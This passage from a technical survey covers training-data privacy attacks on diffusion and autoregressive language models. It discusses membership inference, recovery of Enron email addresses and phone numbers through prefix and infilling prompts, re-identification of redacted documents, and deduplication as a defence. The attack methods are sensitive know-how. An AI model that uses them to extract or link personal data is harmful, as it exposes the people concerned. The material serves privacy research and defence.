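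A service that always returns the most probable tokens would return "Jonas Tolland" every time the attacker asked. But if it accepts blanks anywhere and shows its confidence in each token, the attacker can carry out the missing decoding steps by hand. They would copy "Tolland" into the sentence, leave the first name blank and submit it again. To prevent this, the host would have to restrict infilling, for example by accepting only ordinary prompts with the blanks at the end.

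Companies have a reason to use few steps because generation is faster, but newer models may not lose much recall as a result. DiffusionGemma's developers trained it to generate well in few steps, which could also help it reproduce memorized text that way. The effect of step count on LLaDA may therefore not carry over.

### Membership inference

Being able to choose the mask also helps with membership inference. A diffusion model gives a different loss for every set of masked tokens, compared with only one loss per token from an autoregressive model, and some sets reveal far more about membership than others.

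Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-Tuned Diffusion Language Models*, tested the effect of mask choice by applying 100 random masks to each text. They calculated how much lower the loss was under the fine-tuned model than under the original. That difference varied across masks with a standard deviation of about 0.10, while the average gap between training texts and unseen texts was only about 0.06, so a single mask is an unreliable way to tell whether a text was in the training data.

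Their attack, SAMA, combines many small comparisons. The attacker needs the probabilities from the fine-tuned model and from a reference model, ideally the one the developer started from. SAMA hides 5% of the text at first and increases the share to 50% over 16 steps. At each step it draws 128 random groups of ten hidden tokens and records the share of groups on which the fine-tuned model has the lower loss. With βₜ for that share at step t, the final score is

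score = Σₜ wₜ βₜ, where wₜ = (1/t) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16)

Counting groups instead of averaging losses prevents a few extreme tokens from dominating the score. The weights favour sparse masks, which gave cleaner evidence. The first step counts for about 30% of the score and the last for less than 2%.

On LLaDA, SAMA reached an AUC of 0.850 for scientific papers, 0.876 for code and 0.657 for Hacker News posts. The best earlier attack, which compares the two models' overall losses, reached 0.597, 0.743 and 0.575. At a false-positive rate of 1%, SAMA identified 17.8% of the papers, 25.9% of the code files and 2.7% of the posts. All the attacks targeted the same diffusion models, so these results do not show that diffusion models reveal membership more readily than autoregressive ones.

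SAMA assumes that each comparison on an unseen text is equally likely to favour either model, because neither has trained on it. That is doubtful when fine-tuning improves a model on the whole subject area. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, Shailesh K (2026) fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter diffusion model on six kinds of text. The average loss fell by 2.19 to 2.75 on training texts, but also by 1.39 to 2.12 on unseen ones. Most comparisons would then favour the fine-tuned model for both groups, which makes the two groups' scores harder to separate.

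K used the shape of the loss curve instead. The attack measures the loss with 5%, 20%, 35% and 50% of the text hidden, averaging eight random masks at each level. A memorized text should have a lower curve with a different shape. A classifier then combines these losses with other measurements, 46 in total. To train the classifier, the attacker needs either texts whose membership is known or surrogate models fine-tuned on other data.

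| Attack | Mean AUC | Training texts found, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SAMA | 0.816 | 4.9% |
| 46 measurements, trained on texts of known membership | 0.878 | 27.4% |
| 46 measurements, trained on surrogate models | 0.858 | 19.5% |
| 8 measurements, trained on surrogate models | 0.843 | 19.2% |

The last row may matter most for hosted services. Its eight measurements are losses and entropies (how spread out the model's predictions are), both of which an attacker can calculate from the output probabilities. The versions with 46 measurements also require access to the model's internals.

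The comparison probably overstates the new attack's advantage, because K ran SAMA with four masking levels instead of 16. K also describes the surrogate data as unrelated in subject, but it came from the same six subject areas as the test texts. The evidence comes from only one small model. Code was the hardest material for K's attack but the easiest of the three examples for SAMA on LLaDA, so neither result reliably shows which data is most exposed.

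SAMA's many queries might make it conspicuous on a hosted service. In *JUMP* (ICML 2026), Jun and No criticize it for needing so many and for choosing its masks at random. They propose an attack that takes a single pass, so limiting the number of queries may offer little protection against membership inference.

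## Recovering email addresses and phone numbers: diffusion and autoregressive models compared

Two studies from 2026 attacked both diffusion and autoregressive models trained on the same email addresses and phone numbers from the Enron emails. Luo and colleagues gave the models only the text before the missing address or number, and the autoregressive model leaked far more than the diffusion model. Wang and Asokan also used the text after it, which raised recall for both kinds of model and narrowed the difference between them.

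### Matched models and prefix prompts

Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model from scratch, each with 1.1 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same general text collection, SlimPajama, with the same tokenizer and the same budget of 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Each was then trained on the Enron emails for one pass. Because the two setups were so similar, a difference in leakage probably comes from the training objective.

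The test used 3,000 texts containing an email address and 3,000 containing a US phone number. The model received the 100 tokens before the address or number and had to reproduce it exactly.

Luo and colleagues dropped any email prompt that contained another address. Suppose a prompt includes the invented address "jonas.peake@northquay.example" and ends with "you can reach Mira Tolland at". A model could produce "mira.tolland@northquay.example" by copying the pattern, even if it had never seen her address. Without Peake's address in the prompt, the model has to get the pattern and the domain from its training, although the prompt still contains her name, which is part of the address.

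An item counted as extracted if 10,000 sampled attempts had at least a 50% chance of producing it. That requires a success probability of about one in 14,000 per attempt, by the formula from Hayes and colleagues. A stricter count required a 99% chance, or about one in 2,200 per attempt. The table gives the number of items extracted out of 3,000, with the diffusion models filling one token per step.

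| Model | Emails, 50% chance | Emails, 99% chance | Phones, 50% chance | Phones, 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 1.1B | 213 | 139 | 5 | 3 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B | 16 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA, 8B | 179 | 122 | 23 | 17 |

At the 50% threshold, the attack extracted 7.1% of the email addresses from the autoregressive model and 0.5% from the matched diffusion model, a thirteenfold difference. It extracted too few phone numbers to compare the two models usefully. It extracted two email addresses from a diffusion model with 170 million parameters and ten from one with 629 million, but no phone numbers from either. When the diffusion models filled the whole gap in one step, the attack extracted nothing from the 1.1-billion-parameter model, and nine email addresses and seven phone numbers from LLaDA.

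Luo and colleagues suggest that random masking makes it harder to learn long unbroken stretches of text, whereas next-token training closely matches the test. The models also get different amounts of training on each address. In one pass over the emails, the autoregressive model predicts every token of an address with all the earlier text visible. The diffusion model hides each token with a probability that averages one half, so it predicts only about half of them. When it hides a token, it also hides two thirds of the surrounding text on average.

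A diffusion model may learn less than an autoregressive model from the same amount of training. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) estimates that masked diffusion needs 14 to 16 times as much computation as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss on unseen text. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained both kinds of model for 20,000 steps on a small collection of simple stories. The autoregressive model began to overfit by step 14,000, meaning it kept adapting to the training text while its predictions on other text stopped improving. The diffusion model was still improving at the end. Luo and colleagues have good evidence that a diffusion model leaks less after the same amount of training, but the gap might shrink if the diffusion model trained for longer.

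LLaDA has about seven times as many parameters as the autoregressive model in this test. Before the Enron emails, LLaDA was pre-trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the autoregressive model on 15.6 billion, from different data. The attack extracted nearly as many email addresses from LLaDA as from the smaller autoregressive model, and more phone numbers. A fair comparison at LLaDA's size would need an autoregressive model with 8 billion parameters and the same training. Still, the extraction of 179 addresses from LLaDA after one pass over the emails shows that a large diffusion model can leak personal data through prefix prompts alone.

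### Half of each snippet hidden

Wang and Asokan gave their models more exposure to the emails, fine-tuning LLaDA and Dream for five passes over 10,000 Enron messages. They then hid half of each 100-token snippet, using four of the patterns from their Pile experiment. For each pattern, the hidden half contained an email address in 2,000 snippets and a phone number in 450. The table gives recall in per cent after full fine-tuning, with one token filled per step and no random sampling.

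| Visible tokens | LLaDA, emails | Dream, emails | LLaDA, phones | Dream, phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 1.95 | 0.26 | 1.75 | 3.31 |
| Last 50 | 2.20 | 0.30 | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| First 25 and last 25 | 6.33 | 0.93 | 4.56 | 3.81 |
| Central 50 | 2.71 | 0.46 | 4.56 | 3.53 |

The models recovered more than three times as many email addresses when shown both ends of the snippet as when shown only the beginning. With LoRA fine-tuning, the increase was larger, from 0.51% to 4.55% for LLaDA and from 0.41% to 2.70% for Dream.

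For phone numbers, the central 50 tokens were about as useful as the two ends, so nearby text may matter more than having text on both sides.

Some of these differences are unreliable. Dream's email recall varied between training runs by about twice its average, which suggests that one run produced nearly all the successes. LLaDA's 4.56% for phone numbers with both ends visible had a standard deviation of 2.71 points. The hidden half had to contain the target, so the snippets differed between patterns, and some patterns may have had easier targets.

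With both ends visible, only 28% of the email addresses and 18% of the phone numbers in LLaDA's output were correct. With only the beginning visible, its precision on email addresses was higher, at 34%, but it found far fewer of them.

On Enron emails outside the fine-tuning data, LLaDA recovered at most 0.12% of the email addresses and 0.16% of the phone numbers in any pattern. Before fine-tuning, its recall was at most 0.03% on the emails later used to fine-tune it.

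### Only the address or number hidden

Hiding half of the snippet makes the attack unnecessarily hard, because the model may have to restore dozens of ordinary words as well as the address. An attacker with a redacted copy knows exactly where the address belongs. Wang and Asokan therefore ran a second set of tests in which the gap started at the personal data. They also included LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter autoregressive model fine-tuned on the same emails.

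Targeted infilling was compared with two attacks that start from the text before the email address. In the prefix attack, the model continues that text with its most probable tokens. In the sample-then-rank attack, the attacker samples 16 candidates from the model and ranks them.

The table gives recall in per cent. LLaMA-2 has no entries for targeted infilling because it cannot fill blanks directly.

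| Model | Emails, prefix | Emails, sample-then-rank | Emails, targeted infilling | Phones, targeted infilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7B | 35.9 | 49.9 | – | – |
| LLaDA, 8B | 16.3 | 23.4 | 40.5 | 28.9 |
| Dream, 7B | 2.9 | 4.7 | 10.8 | 35.8 |

Given only the prefix, LLaMA-2 leaked about twice as many email addresses as LLaDA and twelve times as many as Dream, a difference in the same direction as Luo and colleagues' result. LLaDA's rate of 16.3% is about eight times its recall in the test that showed only the first 50 tokens, which suggests that the task is much easier when the prompt runs right up to the address.

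The later text helped all three models. For LLaDA, sample-then-rank added 7.1 percentage points to the prefix result and targeted infilling added 24.2. Sample-then-rank uses the later text only to choose among finished candidates, so much of the extra gain from infilling probably comes from LLaDA having that text while it generates the answer. This is the best evidence from either study that being able to infill makes personal data easier to recover. However, LLaMA-2, which can't infill, leaked more email addresses than LLaDA did under any attack.

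Of the two diffusion models, Dream was weaker on email addresses but stronger on phone numbers. Wang and Asokan report that targeted infilling recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much as the prefix attack across both models and both kinds of data. At those ratios, prefix recall for phone numbers would be roughly 6% to 12% for LLaDA and 8% to 14% for Dream.

Exact recall leaves out near misses. Allowing up to two wrong tokens raises LLaDA's recall to 47.3% for email addresses and 41.3% for phone numbers, and Dream's to 27.0% and 47.9%. Wang and Asokan warn that an attacker could start a search from a near miss. Suppose the tokenizer treats each digit of a ten-digit phone number as one token. If one digit is wrong and the attacker doesn't know which, there are 10 × 9 = 90 alternatives to try. If two are wrong, there are 45 × 81 = 3,645. An attacker could call 90 numbers, but trying 3,645 would be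 difficult without another way to check them.

### Which model leaks more depends on the attacker

In both studies, an attacker with only the beginning of an email would recover more addresses from the autoregressive model. If the attacker has a redacted copy, the right comparison is between the best attack on each model, which gives 49.9% for LLaMA-2 and 40.5% for LLaDA. The autoregressive model is still ahead, but by a much smaller ratio than with the prefix alone.

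LLaDA can become the easier target if a hosted service does not return the probabilities that sample-then-rank needs. An attacker might then be limited to LLaMA-2's most probable continuation of the prefix, which has a recall of 35.9%. Targeted infilling needs only LLaDA's output text, though the service must accept blanks in the middle of a passage.

However, the attacker might also be able to use the recollection prompt from Meng and colleagues, which collected candidates without needing any probabilities, although ranking them did require probabilities. Wang and Asokan did not try the prompt on LLaMA-2, so 35.9% may understate what an attacker could get from its text output alone.

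Sample-then-rank drew 16 candidates from LLaMA-2, while targeted infilling took only one answer from LLaDA. Some of the 14-point gain from sample-then-rank may therefore come from having 16 candidates rather than from the later text. A larger pool could raise LLaMA-2's recall above 49.9%, and sampling and ranking several fillings could also raise LLaDA's above 40.5%.

### Other differences between the models

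The three models differ in much more than their training objective. LLaDA and Dream are both masked diffusion models, yet targeted infilling recovered nearly four times as many email addresses from LLaDA as from Dream. This ratio is larger than the one between LLaMA-2 and LLaDA under the prefix attack. Differences in pre-training could therefore explain much of the ranking, which is why Wang and Asokan call the comparison exploratory.

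Pre-training might also have given LLaMA-2 an advantage. The Enron emails have been public for many years, so any of the three models could have already seen some of them. Wang and Asokan tested the two diffusion models before fine-tuning, and targeted infilling recovered only 1.4% of the email addresses from LLaDA and 2.1% from Dream. They report no such test for LLaMA-2.

Over five passes of fine-tuning, LLaMA-2 predicted each token of an address five times, while a diffusion model would have predicted it two or three times on average. The autoregressive model also made more predictions per token in the study by Luo and colleagues, which used one pass. But the chance that a diffusion model never had to predict a given token falls from one half after one pass to (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, after five. This may partly explain why LLaMA-2 leaked only about twice as many addresses as LLaDA when both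 were given the prefix, whereas Luo and colleagues found a thirteenfold difference. LLaDA's long pre-training is another likely reason, and the two studies also measured success differently.

Targeted infilling also gave the diffusion models the right number of blanks, which a real redacted document might not reveal. This must have inflated the email results somewhat, although an attacker may be able to estimate the length.

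The results for phone numbers suggest that length was not the main cause of the gain. A phone number's length reveals little about it, yet targeted infilling still recovered at least 2.5 times as many phone numbers as the prefix attack. For email addresses, nobody has separated the effect of the length from the effect of the later text. Running targeted infilling with the same number of blanks for every address would separate them.

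Wang and Asokan also induced the memorization they measured, by fine-tuning for five passes over 10,000 emails. A company or hospital might plausibly adapt a model to its own records this way, and the recall figures are most relevant to that situation. They reveal little about personal data that appeared only once among trillions of training tokens, and the 40.5% recall should not be read as an estimate for LLaDA as its developers released it.

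The comparison also lacks an autoregressive model trained to fill in the middle. Such a model could use the later text during generation and would still predict every token on every pass. If it combined LLaMA-2's recall from the prefix with a gain like LLaDA's from infilling, it would leak more than either. The results of von Arx and Dieudonné suggest a smaller gain, since their fill-in-the-middle model relied mainly on the prefix, but they tested passages from books, not personal data.

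### After instruction tuning

Developers often follow this kind of fine-tuning with instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and replies. Wang and Asokan used general-purpose conversations to instruction-tune the LLaDA model that had learned the Enron emails, then repeated the tests that hid half of each snippet.

Email recall fell in all four patterns, while phone recall was about the same or slightly higher in three of them. The order of the patterns stayed the same, so prompts with text on both sides of the gap still recovered more email addresses. Wang and Asokan suggest that training on conversations partly overwrites email addresses because they resemble ordinary language, but doesn't affect short strings of digits. That is plausible but untested. The small increases in phone recall could easily be chance, given how much it varied between training runs.

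After recall falls, a model may still produce the missing addresses later in training. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. At ten points during training, they prompted the model with 25,000 short pieces of web text and recorded which addresses appeared in its output. Some addresses disappeared and later returned, and others first appeared well after the model had trained on them.

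The late appearances mostly depended on similar text in the later training data. Borkar and colleagues identified 177 cases and repeated the relevant stage of training after removing all text that shared names with those addresses. The model then output only 10 of them. Instruction data containing a common surname could therefore lead a model to output an address it saw earlier in training.

An attacker who can fine-tune the model may be able to restore lost recall deliberately. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied autoregressive models whose recall of Enron addresses had fallen after further training on other text. They had each model generate its own pairs of names and addresses, then fine-tuned it on the pairs it found most probable. Recall of the real addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points. The same procedure gave no gain on a model that had never trained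 on those addresses, so the increase depended on what the model had seen before. Nobody has yet tried this on a diffusion model, but LLaDA's weights are public, so anyone can download an instruction-tuned version and fine-tune it again.

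## Telling memorized personal data from a good guess

The text around a gap helps a model recall a passage it has memorized, but it also helps a model guess the missing words in a passage it has never seen. Take an invented email with the address removed:

Please send the revised schedule to ____ before Friday. Thanks, Mira Tolland, Northquay

The missing address is mira.tolland@northquay.example. The text before the gap gives no clue to it, but the signature after it gives a name and a company, and many companies build their addresses from those two things. A person or a model could guess the address without having seen the email, so a correct answer is weak evidence of memorization. If recall rises when the attacker adds the text after the gap, some of the rise may come from guesses based on signatures like this one.

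The attacker gets the address whether the model memorized it or guessed it, but the difference affects which defences can work. Removing Mira Tolland's emails from the training data would prevent the model from memorizing her address, but the model could still construct it from her signature.

### How much of the answer is in the prompt

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of the missing text the prompt already contains. (Xiaoyu Luo also led the study by Luo, Yu and colleagues that compared matched diffusion and autoregressive models.) For missing text s and prompt p, the overlap is

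c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

where LCS is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters that occurs in both, and |s| is the length of the missing text. Before comparing them, the researchers put both in lower case and drop everything except letters and digits. For an email address, they ignore the ending, such as ".com", and calculate the overlap separately for the part before the @ sign, ℓ, and the domain, d. They then average the two, weighted by length:

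c = (|ℓ| × c(ℓ, p) + |d| × c(d, p)) / (|ℓ| + |d|)

In Mira Tolland's address, ℓ is "miratolland", with 11 letters, and d is "northquay", with nine. The words before the gap share at most two letters in a row with either part, such as the "nd" in "send" and the "th" in "the". The overlap is therefore (2 + 2)/20, or 0.20, but the signature raises it sharply.

| Visible text | Longest match with "miratolland" | Longest match with "northquay" | Overlap |
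|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gap only | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Both sides, signed "Mira Tolland" | 11 | 2 | 0.65 |
| Both sides, signed "Mira Tolland, Northquay" | 11 | 9 | 1.00 |

Luo, Chen and colleagues tested three autoregressive models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. Each prompt contained only the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number, so the overlap in their prompts came from names and companies mentioned earlier. The model had one attempt per prompt. All three models were trained on mC4, a public collection of web pages, so the researchers could check which addresses were in the training data.

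The largest model recovered 527 of the email addresses, or 1.08%. The average overlap was 0.90 for those addresses and 0.50 for the ones it missed. Among prompts with an overlap below 0.5, recovery fell to nearly zero in every language. The model recovered 0.23% of the phone numbers, with an average overlap of 0.85 for successes and 0.18 for failures. In many of those cases, the prompt contained a fax number or another extension that differed from the answer by only a digit or two.

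High overlap does not rule out memorization, because a name in the prompt could also help a model retrieve an address it has stored. A test on unseen data is more persuasive. The researchers collected 16,826 more examples whose addresses were not in the training data and found that, at any given level of overlap, the model recovered these about as often as addresses it had trained on. If memorization had contributed much, the model would have recovered the training addresses more often.

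The researchers also prompted the model with a person's name, either alone or with a phone number, and its answers look like guesses too. Of the 172 correct email addresses it produced, 143 were Gmail addresses, typically with the person's name before the @ sign. It had recovered only three of the 172 from their original text as well. Eight membership inference attacks on passages with email addresses did little better than chance.

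A few successes are harder to explain as guesses. The only English phone number that the largest model recovered had an overlap of 0.20, and the only Belarusian email address had an overlap of zero. The Belarusian address may still be a guess, because the measure compares characters and does not match a name in Cyrillic script to the same name in Latin letters. It also understates the overlap when a name is simply rearranged. If the address began "tolland.mira", the longest match with her signature would be "tolland", seven of the 11 letters, although anyone who knew the company's format could guess the address.

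A cue limit also has the opposite fault, because it discards every address that resembles its owner's name, including any that the model memorized. Low recovery below the limit shows that the model memorized few of the unpredictable addresses, but not how many of the predictable ones it memorized.

Luo, Chen and colleagues conclude that cues explain previously reported leaks better than memorization does. Their evidence supports this for models pre-trained on web text, where a typical address might appear once or twice in an enormous collection. They did not test models fine-tuned on a small private dataset, and they did not use text after the gap. They tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose pre-training data included the Enron emails. It recovered 0.95% of the addresses, with an overlap of 0.77 for successes and 0.55 for failures. LLaMA-2, which is about the same size, recovered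 more than a third of its test addresses from the prefix after fine-tuning for five passes over 10,000 Enron emails. The prompts differed, but a gap that wide suggests that results from pre-training are weak evidence about fine-tuned models.

### Filling gaps from other documents

A model can also fill a gap by looking up the answer. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, built a system that does this in three steps:

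1. A search program picks the 100 background documents most similar to the redacted one.
2. For each gap, a second program finds the most relevant passages in those documents.
3. An infilling model reads the passages together with the text on both sides of the gap, and writes an answer.

The system fills one gap at a time, in random order, until none are left. The main infilling model had only 335 million parameters. The table shows the percentage of gaps the model filled exactly.

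| Background documents | Wikipedia biographies | Court rulings | Synthetic clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 0.8 | 18.3 |
| General background | 7.6 | 11.3 | 18.9 |
| Also the other originals, but not the target | 9.6 | 14.3 | 42.3 |
| Also the original of the target | 80.1 | 66.0 | 90.9 |

Charpentier and Lison report in their abstract that the system can recover up to 80% of the gaps. That figure comes from the last row, where the attacker already has the unredacted document and the system only has to find the right passage and copy from it. The third row is closer to a real threat. The clinical notes have the highest figure in that row, probably because the background included other notes about the same patients.

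The percentages also combine easy and hard gaps. With no background documents, the model restored 51% of ordinal numbers, such as "first" or "second", in the biographies, but only 0.8% of the people's names. With every document except the original, it restored 2.5% of the names in the biographies and 14.8% of those in the clinical notes. In the court rulings, it restored less than 1% of the direct identifiers unless it had the original.

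An attacker may not need to fill every gap to work out whom a document is about. Charpentier and Lison trained another model to rank a list of candidates for each document. For the clinical notes, with 85 candidates, the right patient was in the top ten for 57% of the redacted notes. That rose to 78% after the system had filled the gaps using everything except the original note. The researchers warn that these notes are synthetic and may contain artificial clues. For the court rulings, with 127 candidates, the figure rose only from 28% to 29%.

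A masked-infilling attack can harm someone whose data no model has memorized. Suppose a court publishes a ruling about "____, a harbour pilot dismissed after a kidney transplant", and a local newspaper reports that the harbour pilot Mira Tolland is suing her employer. A model given both texts can link Tolland's name to the medical history in the ruling, even if it wasn't trained on either text.

No defence applied while training the infilling model would prevent this. Deduplicating the training data, redacting it and using differential privacy all limit what a model retains from training, but here the name is in the prompt. The publisher of the ruling could remove more of the text, such as the woman's occupation. Charpentier and Lison suggest running an attack like theirs on a redacted document before releasing it.

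Removing names alone offers little protection when the attacker has a good database. *Unsupervised Text Deidentification* (Morris, Chiu and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to match redacted Wikipedia biographies to 728,321 personal profiles. The model found the right profile for 80% of the biographies after a program had removed all the names of people, places and organizations, and for 32% when the researchers had instead removed every word that also appeared in the person's profile. Their own redaction method brought the rate below 1%, but it had to hide about 44% of the words.

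Some of Charpentier and Lison's results may come from memory. The biographies and court rulings are available on the web, and the researchers acknowledge that the infilling model's pre-training data may have included some of them.

### Passages on the borderline

Extra text can also change what a model recalls without supplying any part of the answer. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000 random passages of web text to measure how likely three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were to continue each prefix with the exact next 32 tokens. Each model received the prefix alone, after a related document, and after an unrelated one. A passage counted as extractable if the log-probability of the continuation was above −16. At that threshold, an attacker would need about six million attempts for an even chance of success.

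With 32-token prefixes, Llama 3 had 116 extractable passages without a document and 95 with a related one. The overlap that Satvaty and colleagues report between the two sets implies that 28 passages dropped out and seven came in. With 128-token prefixes, the total rose from 659 to 672, as 24 passages dropped out and 37 came in. Nearly all the changes involved passages close to the threshold, while those well above it stayed extractable whatever text came before them.

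One of the new passages was from Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn". The probability of its continuation was about one in 1.7 billion without the retrieved text, and about one in 6,700 after a retrieved text that included a discussion of words for people who love silence. The retrieved text contained none of the missing lines, but it shared a theme with the poem's opening.

Other examples from the study may not involve memorization. In one, a forum post repeats itself and the prefix contains every word of the continuation, so the model only has to copy. A cue limit would have excluded this passage, because its overlap is 1.

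Satvaty and colleagues always put the extra document before the prefix, so they did not measure the effect of text after a gap. Their results still matter for two-sided tests, because adding a suffix also changes the prompt. Some borderline passages will become extractable and others will stop being extractable just because the prompt changed, and a comparison of totals would miss both changes.

### Controls for a two-sided test

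*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives a formula for counterfactual memorization, the difference that training on a passage makes. If M(S, x) is the success rate on passage x of a model trained on dataset S, then

memorization of x = average M(S, x) over datasets with x − average M(S′, x) over datasets without x

Researchers who cannot afford to train that many models can combine several cheaper controls, each of which catches a different kind of guess.

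| Control | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same test on the base model, before it trains on the private data | Guesses from general knowledge, and data memorized earlier | Patterns learned from the private data, such as an address format |
| Held-out passages from the same source | Guesses based on those patterns | Guesses about a few common items, if the held-out set has different ones |
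| A limit on the overlap between prompt and answer | Answers copied or assembled from the prompt | Nicknames, other scripts and formats learned in training |
| A frequency baseline, which always gives the most common answer | Answers that are right because they are common | Rare answers that are easy to work out |
| An unrelated suffix of the same length | Changes caused by any added text | Guesses based on the true suffix |

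The base model is an essential control for large models. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models revealed more personal data even without fine-tuning. For models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of items an attacker could extract. Without testing the base model, a researcher would have attributed every extracted item to fine-tuning.

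The same address can appear in thousands of a company's emails. If a researcher splits the emails at random into training and held-out sets, many addresses will occur in both, and the model may have memorized the answers to the held-out test. Luo, Chen and colleagues avoided this by removing every held-out address that also occurred in the training data.

The template attacks on clinical BERT did worse than a frequency baseline, a list of common conditions. But frequency can't replace a direct test of memorization. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* found that how often an item occurred in the training data poorly predicted whether the model would reveal it.

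### Applying the controls to the Enron results

With targeted infilling, LLaDA's email recall rose from 1.4% before fine-tuning to 40.5% afterwards. Wang and Asokan conclude that the recovered items are strings from the training data, not guesses.

That conclusion goes too far for email addresses. Fine-tuning on 10,000 emails from one company also teaches a model the company's domain and its format for turning names into addresses. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on Northquay's emails, which don't include Mira Tolland's address. If it has learned the format from jonas.peake@northquay.example, it can produce hers from the name in her signature. The base model could not have learned this format, so the rise from 1.4% to 40.5% includes both memorized addresses and better guesses.

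Wang and Asokan tested held-out Enron emails only with half of each snippet hidden. LLaDA recovered almost none of the held-out addresses, which is good evidence that it had memorized most of the addresses it recovered from the training emails in that test. This evidence does not apply to targeted infilling, where guessing is much easier because the input includes any name next to the gap and shows how many tokens the address has. Even the base model did better with targeted infilling than with half the snippet hidden, where it recovered at most 0.03% of the addresses.

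Running targeted infilling on held-out emails would show how much of the benefit of the later text comes from memory. With R for recall, an estimate is

gain from memory ≈ (R with both sides − R with prefix only) on training emails − (R with both sides − R with prefix only) on held-out emails

For LLaDA's email addresses, the first bracket is 40.5 − 16.3, or 24.2 percentage points. Nobody has published the held-out figures needed for the second bracket, so the ones used here are invented. If recall on held-out emails rose from 4% to 14%, the second bracket would be 10 points, and memorization would account for about 14 of the 24 points. If recall rose only from 0.5% to 1.5%, memorization would account for nearly all 24.

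Wang and Asokan also don't report a cue limit or a frequency baseline. Targeted infilling scores each gap separately, so the same address can count many times. If one address filled 60 of the 2,000 gaps, a model that always gave that address would score 3%. They report no test of the base LLaMA-2 model and no test on held-out data, so LLaMA-2's lead over the diffusion models might partly reflect how well it learned the company's address format.

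Luo, Yu and colleagues removed prompts that contained another email address, so their models couldn't copy the domain from a coworker's address. The models could still use a format learned in fine-tuning. To check for memorization, the researchers compared passages from the Enron emails with passages from a 2007 collection of spam. The models restored the Enron text more easily, but they would probably also do better on Enron emails they had never seen, because they had trained on messages from the same people about the same business.

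The phone numbers are better evidence of memorization. A phone number can't be guessed from a person's name, and learning the company's format might at most reveal the area code and the first few digits. LLaDA recovered 0.3% of the numbers before fine-tuning and 28.9% afterwards, while Dream went from 0.1% to 35.8%. The main doubt is whether some of the snippets also contained a fax number or a colleague's extension, as many of the successful prompts did in the study by Luo, Chen and colleagues. Calculating the overlap for each snippet would settle that without further training.

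## Deduplication and redaction before training

A model cannot memorize text it never trained on, so some defences change the data before training. Deduplication removes extra copies of repeated text, which models memorize most readily. Redaction finds personal data and replaces it with a placeholder. Developers can use either with any training objective, but nearly all the evidence on how well they work comes from autoregressive models.

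### Finding repeated text

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues developed two deduplication methods. The first finds exact repeats by joining all the documents into one long sequence and sorting every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there. Repeated passages end up next to each other in the sorted list, known as a suffix array, so one scan finds them. Wherever two documents share a run of at least 50 tokens, the method deletes the run from one of them.

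The second method finds documents that are almost the same, such as web pages built from one template with different city names. It treats each document as the set of its five-token runs and compares two documents by their Jaccard similarity:

J = number of runs in both documents / number of runs in either document

Comparing every pair of documents would take too long. A technique called MinHash therefore reduces each document to a list of numbers, chosen so that similar documents tend to have matching numbers. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, two documents become a candidate pair with a probability of

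1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that two texts become a candidate pair is 99.5% if their similarity is 0.8, but 30% if it is 0.7 and under 2% if it is 0.6. The program then compares the texts in each candidate pair token by token and treats them as duplicates if they are more than 80% alike.

In C4, the web collection used to train T5, exact-match deduplication removed 7.2% of the tokens, and the MinHash method flagged 3% of the documents. One 61-word sentence occurred 61,036 times, although C4's developers had already removed some duplicates.

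### The effect on autoregressive models

Lee and colleagues trained three autoregressive models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and counted the tokens that belonged to a run of 50 or more tokens copied from the training data.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | After two passes |
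|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

After deduplication, copying fell by a factor of six to fourteen, and the models' perplexity on unseen text was no worse overall. The deduplicated models still copied some training text. Given the first 32 tokens of a training document, they reproduced the continuation more often if the document had duplicates in the original data. Carlini and colleagues, who tested the same three models, suspect that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some repeats.

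Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated a million texts from two language models. The model trained on the original data reproduced 1,427,212 different training passages of 400 characters, while the model trained without exact repeats reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. Deduplication had little effect on the best membership inference attack, which identifies copied passages by comparing the model with a reference model. The attack's AUC was 0.88 before deduplication and 0.87 after.

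Kandpal and colleagues found that models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. If leakage rises with the cube of the number of copies, consistent with those figures, removing one of two copies cuts it by a factor of eight. Part of this rise may occur because much repeated text is boilerplate, which is easy to predict.

Personal data may behave differently. Lukas and colleagues found that their fine-tuned GPT-2 models leaked names in proportion to how often the names occurred in the training data. On that pattern, cutting ten copies to one would reduce leakage tenfold instead of a thousandfold. The undefended models also leaked some items that occurred only once, which deduplication could not have prevented.

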